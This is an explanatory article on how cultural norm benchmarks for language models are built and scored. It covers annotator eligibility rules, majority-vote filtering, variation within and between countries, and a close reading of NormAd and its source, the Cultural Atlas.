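# Measuring cultural norms in AI systems: variation within cultures, changes of context and diaspora communities

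## What a cultural norm benchmark measures

A cultural norm benchmark is a fixed set of questions, with reference answers, that tests a model's knowledge or use of social norms. The model is usually a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learns to produce text from a very large body of writing. Pawar, Park and colleagues (2024) point out in *Survey of Cultural Awareness in Language Models* that most of this writing is Western. People all over the world now ask chatbots how to word a refusal or what to bring to a dinner, and researchers build benchmarks to find out how well the advice holds outside the West.

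A typical item is a question about whether people in a particular country would find a particular behaviour acceptable. The benchmark's builders take the reference answer, the one counted as correct, from a document, a survey or a group of annotators (people they recruit to answer or label items). The model's score is the share of items on which it gives the reference answer.

### Norms, habits and values

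A social norm is a shared standard about which behaviour is acceptable or expected in a given situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) distinguishes norms from habits such as brushing one's teeth in the morning, which most people would do whether or not they expected others to. It also describes the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which people prefer to follow a norm on condition that they believe others follow it and think they should too. These beliefs can be wrong. In a study that Dawes described in 1972, every landlord was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but the same landlords guessed that only half of other landlords would. Benchmark builders would have got different reference answers depending on whether they asked these landlords what they would do themselves or what other landlords there would do.

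Psychologists make a related distinction between descriptive norms (what people commonly do) and injunctive norms (what people commonly approve of). *Behavioral contagion on social media* gives organ donation as an example of the two differing, since many people think it is noble but far fewer sign up as donors.

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose questionnaires many international surveys use, treats values as desirable goals that hold across situations, such as honesty or obedience, whereas norms usually concern specific actions or situations. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, Schwartz (2023) warns against inferring one from the other. His example is a four-item test that sorts people into "materialists" and "post-materialists" by the goals they choose for their country. Replacing the goal "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs" changes how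 many people count as materialists, and whether the number rises or falls depends on whether people are more worried about inflation or unemployment at the time.

Polling on shoes shows how much the choice of what to measure matters. CBS News' *Most Americans are "shoes off" at home* reports a YouGov poll of 1,181 American adults from May 2023. Nearly two in three take their shoes off in their own homes. Most do not ask guests to do so, including two thirds of the people who go shoeless themselves. Nearly all would find it reasonable if a host asked them to remove their shoes. So the answer to "Do Americans take their shoes off indoors?" is yes if the question is about habit at home, but no if it is about what hosts ask of guests. The figures don't measure the values behind these responses, which may include cleanliness for hosts who ask and putting guests at ease for those who don't.

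Benchmarks often fail to distinguish between describing a group's morality and prescribing one. In *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP*, a survey of 127 publications in natural language processing (the branch of computer science that deals with text), Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen found that the field often overlooks this difference. An item's wording doesn't settle which of the two it does. In *Cultural Compass*, Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026) classified example items from NormAd, a benchmark built from written guides, as descriptive, prescriptive or both. They labelled one item purely descriptive even though it says that in Singapore one "must always" address the eldest person in a household politely, which reads more like a command than a report.

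### From a question to a score

A team might want to include the question "Should a guest remove their shoes in a host's home?" in a benchmark.

The team begins by choosing a population, which nearly always requires a cultural proxy, an observable attribute, such as country or language, that stands in for a person's culture. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 90 papers and found none that explicitly defined culture. Region served as a proxy in 37 of them, language in 35, and both in 17. If the team picks "the United States" and the benchmark has one entry per country, it can't record disagreement between regions. In an American poll, YouGov's *A third of hosts who always take off their own shoes never...*, 58% of people in the South never asked guests to remove their shoes, while 61% in the Midwest did so at least sometimes.

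Next the team needs people or texts. Pawar and colleagues list the usual sources: experts, paid crowdworkers, web pages, existing surveys and datasets, and items that a language model drafts. Teams that recruit people generally screen them, for the good reason that they want annotators who know the place. The screens differ a lot:

- Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *CulturalBench*, a benchmark that covers 45 countries and regions, selected annotators by nationality and by where they mainly lived before the age of 18.
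- *JuICE* (2026) required them to have spent at least half their lives in the target country.
- *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026) required ten years' residence and two parents who are natives and live in the country too.
- Varimalla, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *VideoNorms*, accepted only "monocultural" annotators, checking among other things their first language and whether they described themselves that way.
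- *Evaluating Cultural and Social Awareness of LLM Web Agents* (2024), on AI systems that operate websites, added a check that each candidate's surname was common in the culture.

This step excludes migrants and many members of a diaspora, the people, including descendants of migrants, who live outside a country or region of origin and keep ties to it. Someone who moved from Dhaka to Detroit at fifteen meets *JuICE*'s residence rule for Bangladesh until she is thirty and its rule for the United States from then on, even if nothing else about her has changed. Her American-born daughter never meets the rule for Bangladesh unless she moves there. The parentage rule in *LLMs as Cultural Archives* would also keep the daughter out of an American panel, and the surname check could exclude members of long-settled minorities. Each rule gives a more uniform sample of one kind of resident, but the benchmark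 still carries the name of the whole country.

Benchmark items tend to leave out the situation. *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment* (Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Denmark, where people generally avoid small talk on public transport unless the train is late. A multiple-choice item about small talk on Danish trains has a correct answer only if it says whether the train is late. The shoe item has the same problem. When YouGov asked 1,000 American adults what they prefer to do with their shoes as guests, 55% said they do whatever the host wants, and the rest split evenly between shoes off and shoes on. An item that offers only "remove" and "keep on" forces the majority to pick an answer that doesn't match their preference.

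The team then merges the answers. For *CulturalBench*, Chiu and colleagues asked five annotators about each question and kept an answer as correct only if at least four chose it. They discarded questions with no such answer, and the pool shrank from over 3,000 to 1,696. Some of the discarded questions were presumably bad, since annotators could mark a question as unanswerable or say they didn't know. But the rule also removes good questions on which people differ. Suppose 60% of a population would answer yes to a yes-or-no question and the five annotators are drawn from it at random. The chance that at least four say yes is about 34%, and the chance that at least four say no is about 9%. In the remaining cases, a little under 58%, the question is discarded. A question on which 95% of people agree is kept about 98% of the time. A benchmark made this way over-represents matters on which people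 agree, and its high human scores (92.4% in *CulturalBench*) partly reflect that selection.

*CulturalBench* has 142 questions with more than one correct answer. For example, chopsticks and spoons may both be correct for the utensils that Chinese people use every day. This is an improvement on allowing a single answer, but the correct answers are still practices that nearly all the annotators recognised side by side. Each one needed four votes out of five, so a practice that two annotators out of five endorse counts as false.

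In the last step, the team sends the item to the model, usually with the country's name in it, and scores the reply against the reference answer. The format alone can change the score substantially. On *CulturalBench*'s multiple-choice version, OpenAI's o1, the best of 29 models tested, scored 89.6%. When Chiu and colleagues turned each question into four true-or-false judgements and required all four to be right, its score fell to 61.4%. They also tested a crude rule that picks whichever option lies closest to the country's name in a numerical map of word meanings. It got 40.4% of the multiple-choice questions right without using the question, compared with 25% for guessing.

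In an invented example, a team asks 1,000 people in one country whether a guest should take off their shoes, and 600 say yes and 400 say no. The reference answer is therefore "yes". A model that answers "yes" every time scores 100% on the item. A model that matches the population by answering "yes" in 60% of runs and "no" in 40% scores 60% on average. A model that replies that opinion is divided and that the guest should check whether the host is wearing shoes scores zero if the format accepts only a yes or a no. The scoring discards the 40% who said no, so the reference answer and all three scores would be the same if only 50 people, or none, had said no.

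A model can therefore score well on such a measure and still represent the population poorly. *Whose Norms?* (2026) offers some evidence of this. It compared models with people in five countries on dilemmas between a cultural norm and a personal preference. Models could match the majority's choice, but the best correlation between models and people was only 0.24 on the response distribution, the share of people giving each possible answer. Participants agreed with each other least when they judged their own country.

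### Variation between countries and within them

How much a single national answer leaves out depends on where the variation lies. Between-society variation is the difference between the average judgements of different societies. Within-culture variation is the difference in norms or judgements among people assigned to the same culture. Statisticians compare the two through variance, the average squared distance from the mean, and the usual summary is the intraclass correlation:

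intraclass correlation = between-group variance ÷ (between-group variance + within-group variance)

The share of variation in answers that lies between groups runs from 0, where all groups have the same average, to 1, where everyone in a group gives the same answer and answers differ only between groups. Storing one answer per country amounts to assuming that this share is 1.

Suppose people in two countries rate how rude it is to keep one's shoes on in a host's home. Ratings in both countries follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with the same spread, measured by the standard deviation, and the two averages differ by half a standard deviation. If one person is picked at random from each country, the gap between their ratings averages 0.5 standard deviations. Because both people's ratings vary, the gap has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. Dividing 0.5 by 1.41 gives 0.35,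 which on the normal curve means that the person from the stricter country gives the higher rating only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If the two countries have equal populations, the intraclass correlation is about 6%. For the 64% to rise to 90%, the averages would have to differ by 1.8 standard deviations, and the intraclass correlation would be about 45%.

The problem is starker with yes-or-no answers. Suppose 60% of people say yes in one country and 40% in the other, again with equal populations. The between-country variance is 0.01 and the total variance is 0.25, so the intraclass correlation is 4%. Two people drawn at random, one from each country, give the same answer 48% of the time. The benchmark would still store "yes" for one country and "no" for the other.

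Averages are still useful. Someone writing advice for ten thousand visitors gains from knowing that one country is stricter, even if it tells them little about any particular host. How useful an average is has to be determined from data for each question. In *Whence differences in value priorities?*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) analysed three large datasets, including the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey, with 84,887 respondents in 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. This finding doesn't necessarily apply to norms, because two countries can agree that politeness matters but have opposite rules about wearing shoes indoors.

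### Why annotators split

Suppose three of five annotators say a guest should remove their shoes and two say the guest need not. This disagreement has at least three possible explanations, and they call for different fixes.

The annotators may picture the same visit but hold different standards, as Americans of different ages seem to. In the CBS News poll, nearly half of adults under 30 ask guests to take their shoes off, and very few of those over 45 do. Asking more people gives a better estimate of this split but doesn't remove it, and an accurate benchmark would record it.

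The five may also disagree because they are picturing different visits. One might imagine a snowy evening at a friend's flat and another a summer party with the garden door open. If they were told which visit was meant, all five might agree. In that case, a record of "60% yes" would be misleading because it describes no actual situation, and it would be better to write two items. Some norms already include the condition. According to one of the NormAd items that Cheng and colleagues discuss, it is acceptable in Chile to arrive slightly late to a social gathering but not to a business meeting.

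Five people may also be too few to show how common a view is. By a standard calculation, if three out of five people say yes, support in the population could be anywhere from about 15% to about 95%. If 600 out of 1,000 say yes, the range is roughly 57% to 63%. A larger sample fixes only this problem, and would still leave out anyone the eligibility rules exclude.

Published agreement figures usually mix the three, sometimes with other things. Varimalla and colleagues had three annotators check descriptions of norms in 15-second clips from American and Chinese television series. All three agreed on 54.0% of the American items and 14.2% of the Chinese ones. A Google model had drafted the descriptions, and the annotators changed between 42% and 53% of the fields for the Chinese shows, against 18% to 26% for the American ones. Much of the gap in agreement may therefore come from different people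 correcting worse drafts in different ways, rather than from Chinese viewers disagreeing more about norms. Full agreement also required the annotators to match on the context, the type of norm and its exact wording, as well as on whether the character had broken it. The benchmark keeps only 542 of the 1,011 items, those on which all three annotators agreed or, after a two-to-one split and two extra votes, four of five did. It does not test models on the items where all three annotators differed, which make up 40.8% of the Chinese set.

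## The case against treating countries as cultures, and the case for it

Methodological nationalism is the assumption that the nation-state is the natural unit for studying society. Anthropologists have criticised it for decades. Gupta and Ferguson, for example, argued in 1992 that states are political constructions shaped by colonisation, movement across borders and economic change, so a border need not enclose one coherent culture. A benchmark with one entry per country relies on the assumption that each country has a single coherent culture.

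### What benchmark builders take culture to be

*Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, a position paper by AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), applies this criticism to benchmarks. They chose 20 benchmarks by hand, read them closely and sorted them by how the builders frame culture. The four framings are knowledge (facts about food or holidays that a model can recall), preference (attitudes that a group shares and a survey can measure), dynamics (what people do in a particular situation) and bias (stereotypes a model may repeat).

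A knowledge item about shoes would cover whether guests in a country take them off, and a preference item would cover how acceptable people there find it to keep them on. A dynamics item might involve a host who says "don't worry about your shoes" while standing in her socks. A bias item might test whether the model assumes that every family of Asian descent has a shoe rule. Most well-known benchmarks rely on the knowledge and preference framings.

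AlKhamissi and colleagues also list six faults. Their chart has 21 rows, one more than the 20 benchmarks they count, and marks the faults as follows:

| Fault | Rows marked, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Drawing on online platforms whose users are mostly Western, urban and male | 20 |
| Treating a few annotators as representatives of a culture | 16 |
| Reducing moral judgement to rating scales or yes-or-no answers | 7 |
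| Treating countries as cultures | 6 |
| Treating the majority answer as a consensus | 6 |
| Leaving out the context | 4 |

These readings come from one team and aren't entirely consistent. The team didn't mark NormAd as treating countries as cultures, although it covers 75 countries, so the count of six is probably too low.

SeaExam and LLM-GLOBE are two of the benchmarks with the mark. SeaExam, which tests models on Southeast Asia, merges Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label. LLM-GLOBE, which scores models' free-text answers on a set of values from an international research programme, treats Arabic as "Middle Eastern culture". AlKhamissi and colleagues object that equating a language with a culture overlooks diasporas. If language determined culture, an Arabic speaker who grew up in Marseille would count as Middle Eastern, but her brother who speaks only French would not.

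AlKhamissi and colleagues propose that social scientists help lead every stage of the work and that community members help write the scenarios. They also want annotators to be able to explain or qualify their answers, and builders to record disputes as data and accept several answers where people disagree. The benchmark would still include nationality, as one layer alongside local, transnational and diasporic ties. AlKhamissi and colleagues don't build such a benchmark, so it is unclear what one would cost or whether its scores would be comparable from place to place.

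### Proxies in place of a theory

In *Culture is Not Trivia*, Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025) trace several of these faults to a single cause. They collected the limitations that researchers acknowledged in 57 papers on culture and language technology. The researchers mentioned covering too few cultures in 40% of the papers, hiding differences within groups in 28%, and using static data in 12%. More than a third of the papers used nationality to draw boundaries between cultures.

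Zhou and colleagues argue that these problems all come from having no theory of what culture is. Without one, researchers need a proxy for the cultural group, and they often use nationality because it is easy to get, which makes the groups coarse. They also need a proxy for the content of a culture. One team collects foods, another etiquette and a third values from surveys, but no framework relates the three or shows what is missing, so coverage stays thin. The result is a list of facts from one moment, whereas people renegotiate norms as they deal with each other.

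The theory they propose comes from sociocultural linguistics, which studies how people use language to place themselves and others socially. Its first principle is that identity emerges in interaction, so a fixed list goes out of date. Identity also has several levels, from nationality down to a role in one conversation, so no single border captures it. People signal identity through words and habits that others associate with a group, and each identity gets its meaning from contrast with others. Any account of identity is partial, so complete coverage can't be the goal.

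The paper's most specific criticism follows from the principle about signals, which linguists call indexicality. Saying "pop" for a fizzy drink is evidence that an American comes from the Midwest. Once people notice this, "Midwesterners say pop" becomes common knowledge, and people can keep believing such things after the facts change. Pittsburghers' reputation for being unpretentious goes back to the city's industrial working class, though many residents now work in health care or higher education. A program that searches the web for statements of the form "in group X, people do Y" therefore collects what writers believe about group X. It also misses any norm too ordinary for people to mention.

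Zhou and colleagues conclude that datasets made this way can only contain stereotypes. They use "stereotype" in a technical sense, to mean a habit that people comment on, so a stereotype can be true. The criticism also has less force against surveys that ask people for their own judgement. The dataset in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) separates the two kinds of evidence by having participants answer value questions once for themselves and once for most people in their culture, but it still classifies each participant by country.

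For the long run, Zhou and colleagues suggest collecting exchanges in which people assert or dispute a norm, with enough context to interpret them. For now, they recommend localization, the software industry's practice of adapting a product to a defined audience. A team building a health chatbot would first specify its users and tasks, and might find that medical literacy matters more than nationality. Localization helps less with general-purpose chatbots, whose users and tasks nobody can list in advance. The diagnosis also explains why researchers use countries as a rough stand-in for cultures better than it explains why some places are thinly covered, since even a team with an excellent theory would have to find and pay annotators in places like Papua New Guinea.

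Oh, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Culture is Everywhere*, extend the criticism to tests that nobody labels as cultural. They cite a finding that 28% of MMLU, a widely used exam of general knowledge, requires culturally sensitive knowledge, and that accounting for this can change model rankings. Koreans, for example, often open a message to a superior with a remark about the season or the weather. Tests of email writing rarely allow for this, and a grader used to English business style might mark the remark down as padding.

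In benchmarks built from surveys, two countries' averages can differ even if people in both hold the same view, because people use rating scales differently. Chinese and Japanese raters tend to choose the midpoint, while Americans readily give high scores.

Much of this evidence comes from comparisons between countries. Oh and colleagues can say that a scale works differently in Japan and the United States only because Japanese raters share something that American raters lack. People who defend the country as a unit of analysis start from the same premise.

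### Why researchers keep the country

One reason for treating countries as cultures is practical. *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) quotes Geert Hofstede, the Dutch psychologist whose national scores dominate research on cultural values, as saying that nations are "usually the only kind of units available for comparison". Survey organisations generally design their samples to represent national populations, so researchers who want to compare other groups have to adjust the samples first, for example by reweighting each ethnic group by age and sex.

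Another reason is that political, economic and educational institutions mostly stop at the border, as do most laws. For example, almost every country has a single national rule about which side of the road to drive on.

Wan, Chen and Chang (2025), in *InsideOut*, rely on this second reason. They had models write interviews between a reporter and a local person in ten countries, and justified using countries as their unit by quoting Inglehart and Baker (2000), who called the nation "a key unit of shared experience". They also note that other researchers use countries, but this shows only that the practice is common.

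Their experiment needs little justification, however. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the reporter as an outsider in 6.5% of the scripts set in the United States and 72.5% of those set in Papua New Guinea, as judged by another model. The prompts differed only in the country and the interviewee's name, so the comparison measures how a model responds to those names, and it is valid however varied the people of Papua New Guinea are.

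In 2012 Minkov and Hofstede tested whether national borders matter to people's values. They grouped 299 administrative regions in 28 countries by their average answers to World Values Survey questions. If borders didn't matter, regions should often group with similar regions abroad. According to the summary in *Clustering of 316 European Regions on Measures of Values* (2013), regions in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the English-speaking world tended to form national clusters instead. In sub-Saharan Africa, 58 of 64 regions did so.

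Administrative regions can hide differences, though. If a country's two ethnic groups are mixed in the same proportions in every region, every region will have the national average, however much the groups disagree. van Pinxteren (2019), in *National Culture and Africa Revisited*, therefore repeated the test with 187 ethnolinguistic groups in 26 sub-Saharan countries, using a different survey, the Afrobarometer. About 67% of the groups clustered with others from their own country. All 12 Liberian groups were in the same cluster, but Uganda's 14 groups were in nine different clusters and Zambia's four were in four. Even 67% may overstate the role of nationality, because some of the questions were about the president's performance and the national economy, and people in one country are judging the same president and economy.

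*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) uses the World Values Survey to measure how far answers diverge between pairs of groups that differ in one attribute. Differences in country mattered more than differences in gender, age, education or income. A pair that differs in country diverges more than a pair that differs in one of the other attributes about 82% to 92% of the time, depending on the attribute. Country is therefore the best of the five proxies, but the analysis did not include ethnicity, religion or occupation.

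The complaint about static data also has an answer, at least for broad values. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes two axes on which the World Values Survey places societies, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from a concern with security to self-expression. Scores on these axes correlate above 0.9 from one round of the survey to the next. The axes explain about 71% of the variance between societies, which is about 7% of the total if a tenth of all variation lies between societies.

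### How much variation lies between countries

Published estimates of the share of variation that lies between countries are low. Taras and colleagues pooled 558 studies that used Hofstede's framework, which scores people on individualism, acceptance of unequal power, competitiveness and discomfort with uncertainty. They also report estimates from Hofstede himself, from Gerhart and Fang's reanalysis of his data, and from an earlier pooled analysis by Steel and Taras. *The economics of global personality diversity* (2025) gives a comparable figure for personality, based on data from 760,242 people in 135 countries.

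| Estimate | What it covers | Share of variance between countries |
|---|---|---|
| Hofstede, 1980 | Individual survey answers about values | 4.2% |
| Gerhart and Fang, 2005 | Hofstede's data, reanalysed | 1–7% |
| Steel and Taras, 2010 | Pooled studies of values | 10–30% |
| Taras and colleagues | Averages of samples in 558 studies of values | 16–21% |
| *The economics of global personality diversity* | 30 personality traits of individuals | 3.3% for the median trait |

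The figures differ partly because Taras and colleagues had only each sample's average, not individual answers. Averaging removes most of the variation among a sample's members, which makes the share of variation between countries look larger than it would be for individuals. Individual answers can make that share look too small, because people may answer the same question differently on different days, which adds to the variation within a country. The lowest figures therefore probably understate how much people's settled values differ between countries.

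Most of these estimates depend on Hofstede's framework, which even Minkov (2017), in *A revision of Hofstede's model of national culture*, says "rests partly on faith" and has never been fully replicated. None of the estimates is about norms, and the share of variation that lies between countries could be much higher for a norm backed by law. But using one answer per country implies that this share is 100%, and all the estimates are far below that.

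Regions can cluster by country even when country explains little of the variation between people. Minkov and Hofstede tested whether national averages are distinct, while Taras and colleagues tested whether people in the same country are alike, so their findings are compatible. Suppose the total variance of a rating is 100, with 4 between countries and 96 within them, and regions of the same country don't differ. National averages then have a standard deviation of 2, and individuals within a country have one of about 9.8. The average of 400 people from one region will typically miss the national average by about 0.5 (9.8 divided by the square root of 400). With a few dozen such questions, a computer could sort the regions by country almost perfectly, even though knowing a person's country would barely help predict their answer to any one question.

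### Where a national average helps and where it misleads

According to Taras and colleagues, a country works as a proxy for culture when people within it differ little and people in different countries differ a lot. A builder can check both conditions for each question. If 95% of people in one country say yes and 5% do in another of equal size, 81% of the variance in answers is between the countries, so using one answer per country loses little information. For the 60–40 splits in the previous section, the share was 4%.

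National averages are also the right data when the question is about countries. An economist studying whether corruption correlates with particular values has to use national figures, because corruption indices are reported by country. A test of whether a model exaggerates or understates the differences between countries also needs national averages.

Country scores mislead when someone uses them to draw conclusions about a smaller group or a person, a mistake statisticians call the ecological fallacy. *Fashion Founded on a Flaw* (2013) gives an example from management research, the inference that industrial relations in the United States are aggressive because the country scores as "masculine". The score is an average of individuals' answers to a questionnaire and contains no information about how unions and employers negotiate.

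A view can also be distinctive of a country without being typical of it. Oh and colleagues point out that framing gun control as a matter of individual liberty is a predominantly American position, yet many Americans put public safety first. A benchmark that rewards a model for giving the distinctively American answer would penalise it for agreeing with those Americans.

Benchmark builders often concede that norms vary within countries but still treat countries as cultures. *The Culture Within* (2026) cites Taras and colleagues on this variation, yet introduces a benchmark built from profiles of 75 countries. Taras and colleagues had complained about the same habit in management research, where authors add a paragraph on the limits of national scores and then use the scores.

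### Whether smaller groups solve the problem

The obvious response is to divide countries into regions. Researchers have published separate scores for the German-, French- and Italian-speaking parts of Switzerland and for English- and French-speaking Canada. Taras and colleagues object that these reports often leave out the variation within each region, and so treat regions as uniform, just as others treat countries. Smaller areas may be more uniform, but many of them will also resemble each other, and values can differ between mailroom staff and executives in the same building.

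Zhou and colleagues describe a similar experience in sociolinguistics, where researchers moved from broad categories such as class and gender to local communities, then found that they were still treating membership of those communities as fixed.

Some regions do differ in an orderly way. *Is “regional culture” a meaningful concept?* used 18,768 respondents in 60 Russian regions and found that regional averages range from individualist to collectivist much as national averages do, and that a region's position is related to its wealth, as a nation's is. But this is again a finding about averages, which can follow this pattern across samples of roughly 300 people per region even when people within a region disagree.

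The right unit may also be larger than a country. *Reciprocity or community* (2021) describes an experiment by Gächter, Herrmann and Thöni in 16 locations, in which players decided how much to contribute to a common fund. The locations belonged to six groups of culturally similar countries, and contributions were very similar within each group. Taras and colleagues used a statistical procedure to sort their samples by values. Between four and eight classes were enough for the whole world, and wealth and occupation predicted membership better than geography did. In the same data, seven occupational categories accounted for about half the variation in acceptance of unequal power. However, samples of students and of managers also differ in age and income, so those differences may explain some of the variation attributed to occupation.

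Combining attributes divides a survey sample into small groups. Five regions, three age bands, two sexes and four levels of education make 120 groups, so a national survey of 1,000 people would have about eight in each, too few to show how common a view is in that group.

Much of the objection to treating countries as cultures is an objection to storing one answer per group, which applies to groups of any size. If opinion in every region of a country splits 60 to 40, recording that split once for the whole country is more accurate than storing "yes" for each region. A builder who records splits still has to decide who belongs to which group, such as whether a Somali family in Minneapolis counts towards the figures for Somalia, the United States, both or neither, and using smaller regions doesn't make that decision any easier.

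## Benchmarks built from written guides and online posts

Recruiting annotators in dozens of countries is slow and expensive, so some teams start from existing descriptions of how people behave, found in etiquette guides, encyclopedias or social media posts. They usually have a language model turn the text into test items. Whoever wrote the text has already decided which group a norm belongs to and how firmly to state it.

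### How NormAd turns a guide into a test

*NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2025) takes its norms from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian website that profiles cultures around the world. It uses the site's etiquette pages for 75 countries. These pages have sections on topics such as eating, visiting and gifts, with about five to ten norms in each section.

For each section, they gave the norms to OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and had it write nine short stories, each with a rule of thumb and a value, meaning a more general principle behind the rule. The character follows the rule in three stories (labelled "yes") and breaks it in three ("no"). The other three ("neutral") are unrelated to their rule. GPT-4 then checked that the stories, rules and values fitted together. After rewriting or discarding those that didn't, the team had 2,633 stories.

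The model being tested reads a story and answers whether the character's behaviour was acceptable, with "yes", "no" or "neither". In a story about Egypt, Michael finishes everything on his plate at a friend's dinner party to show how much he enjoyed the meal. The label is "no". Along with the story, the model sees one of three things:

- the rule, which is that leaving a little food on the plate is correct because it signifies abundance and shows appreciation
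- the country and the value, here "Egypt" and appreciation for the host's effort
- only the country, "Egypt"

The task requires careful reading but no knowledge of Egypt when the rule is given, and prior knowledge of the norm when only the country is given. The middle condition, which gives the value, is meant to be easier than giving only the country, but the value doesn't always help. Someone who knows only that guests should appreciate the host's effort might well conclude that Michael was right to finish his food.

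### What people and models scored

Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026) reran the test on newer models in *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*, using a corrected release with 2,615 stories. The table shows how often the models' answers matched the labels.

| | With the rule | With country and value | With only the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Rao and colleagues) | 95.6% | 91.6% | not tested |
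| GPT-4 (Rao and colleagues) | 87.6% | 62% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B (Rao and colleagues) | 81.8% | 59% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-luna (Singh and colleagues) | 89.5% | 62.6% | 55.9% |
| Gemini-3.8-flash (Singh and colleagues) | 92.8% | 71.5% | 65.3% |

The human figures come from few people. Two Indian graduate students judged 480 stories with the rule in front of them. For the middle condition, three students from each of India, China and South Korea judged 12 stories per country. With 36 stories in all, a score of 91.6% is compatible with a true rate from about 78% to 97%. Rao and colleagues didn't test people who were given only the country, so there is no human figure to compare with the lowest model scores.

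Rao and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 may have had an advantage because it wrote the stories. Models could still make mistakes when they were given the rule. For example, one rule was to give flowers in odd numbers but never 13. In the story, Anna brings 11 roses, and the older GPT-3.5 judged this unacceptable, though 11 is odd.

In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment*, Ki, Rudinger and colleagues (2025) tested seven small open models, which scored between 42.8% and 51.0% without the rule and between 63.5% and 70.7% when given the rule. Always answering "yes" would have scored 35.8%. When two of these models exchanged arguments and a larger model settled their disagreements, one pair reached 80.4%. The models had the rule throughout these debates, so they got better at applying a stated norm, not at knowing about any culture.

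When models are given only the country, much of the shortfall in their scores comes from the neutral stories, so low scores aren't necessarily a sign of ignorance. In one neutral story about Mexico, Alex is having lunch at a friend's house and offers some of his meal to an unexpected guest. The accompanying rule is that it's okay to compliment food whatever one thinks of it. The label is "neutral" because the story has nothing to do with compliments. A model given only "Mexico" as context doesn't have the rule, so "yes" is a sensible answer.

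Of the 2,615 stories in the corrected release, 797 are neutral, so a model that never answers "neither" can score at most 69.5%. Given only the country, Gemini-3.8-flash got none of the neutral stories right, so its overall score of 65.3% means it was right on about 94% of the stories that follow or break the norm.

Singh and colleagues confirmed this by asking models two separate questions: whether a norm applied to the story at all and, in the stories where one did, whether the behaviour was acceptable. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the seven models averaged 0.05 on the first question and 0.53 on the second when given only the country. The drop in the benchmark's headline score therefore reflects the missing rule more than models' knowledge of a country's etiquette.

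### What happens to a qualifier

Rao and colleagues illustrate their process with the Atlas's text on India. According to the text, Indians may have dietary restrictions that depend on their faith, and people consider the left hand unclean because they generally use it to wash themselves. GPT-4 Turbo turned the second point into the rule that it is correct to eat with the right hand or with both hands together. The corresponding value was respect for personal hygiene and "intercultural boundaries". In the story, Lisa reaches for a cookie with her left hand.

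The explanation about washing is missing, though readers could have used it to judge whether the norm extends to a dry biscuit. The point about diet could not have become a rule in the same form, because Rao and colleagues told the model to leave religion out of the rules. They also excluded geography, festivals and "any other identification", so that a rule would not reveal the culture.

An invented Atlas entry might read, "In rural areas, older people expect guests to remove their shoes." The phrase "in rural areas" would probably be cut because it refers to geography. "Older people" might survive, but it would matter only if the story gave the host's age. Without both qualifiers, the rule becomes "One must remove one's shoes when entering a home", and a story about a guest who keeps them on in a young couple's city flat is labelled "no". A check that the Atlas text supports the rule should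 catch this, since a claim about older villagers doesn't support a claim about everyone. Rao and colleagues don't report how often it did, so the likely loss of such qualifiers is an inference from their instructions.

Some conditions remain, as in the items on lateness in Chile and on addressing the eldest person in a Singaporean household. These conditions describe the occasion or the person the behavior is directed at, which are easy to include in a story. A qualifier about who holds the norm is harder to keep, because the label is a single verdict for the whole country.

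In another Indian item, the rule is that people should "generally" pass objects with the right hand or both hands. Alice passes a plate with her right hand and is marked correct, but a character who used the left would be marked wrong, despite the word "generally".

The instructions also required rules to "prescribe some direction", with openings such as "One must", so a description of what many people do could turn into a command. The rules had to concern actions that are appropriate in the given country but inappropriate in others. This selects for differences, so a model could score badly on the resulting items even if it correctly described most of the etiquette that the country shares with its neighbours.

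A story can also leave out the detail that its rule depends on. Rao and colleagues gave the model worked examples set in invented countries. In one of these countries, Kalevonia, guests are expected to take off their shoes. In the story, John is so excited to see his friend that he rushes straight into the house. The answer given is that his behavior is unacceptable, but the story never mentions his shoes.

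Rao and colleagues had crowdworkers from the United States, Mexico and India compare a sample of 300 finished items with the Atlas. By majority vote, 86% of the rules came from the Atlas text for the relevant country, and 87% of the labels were correct given the story and the rule. These checks measure how faithfully the items follow the Atlas, not how well the Atlas describes the 75 countries.

### Who described the norms

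According to its *About* page, the Cultural Atlas is a joint project, begun in 2016, of SBS (a national broadcaster in Australia), an education company and a government body for multicultural affairs. It aims to help Australians get along with migrants. The profiles are organized by country because the Australian government's migration records are organized that way.

That purpose determined which countries are in the benchmark. According to the Cultural Atlas's *FAQ*, the first profiles covered the biggest migrant populations in Australia's 2016 census, and later ones follow roughly in order of size. The list in the *2026 Product Catalogue* (2026) from Mosaica, the Atlas's publisher, includes Malta, Samoa and Tonga but not Nigeria, which has over 200 million people. NormAd's 75 countries are therefore a sample of where Australians come from, and an average score across them isn't a world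 average.

It also affected who described the norms. Rao and colleagues refer to "extensive global community interviews", but the FAQ describes the contributors as "predominantly Australian-based community members and researchers". It adds that some content may reflect an Australian context, although the editors intend it to be useful globally. A test of a country's norms may therefore be based partly on descriptions by members of its diaspora.

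The editors say that each profile covers the dominant culture and describes the surroundings a first-generation migrant is likely to know. They caution that people who settled in Australia decades ago may see their country of origin differently from those who live there today, and that many descriptions fit the second generation less well. The editors may also give extra space to groups that find it easier to migrate to Australia, such as a religious minority that is small in its home country but makes up a large share of the migrants. Profiles describe how people communicate by comparing them with Australians.

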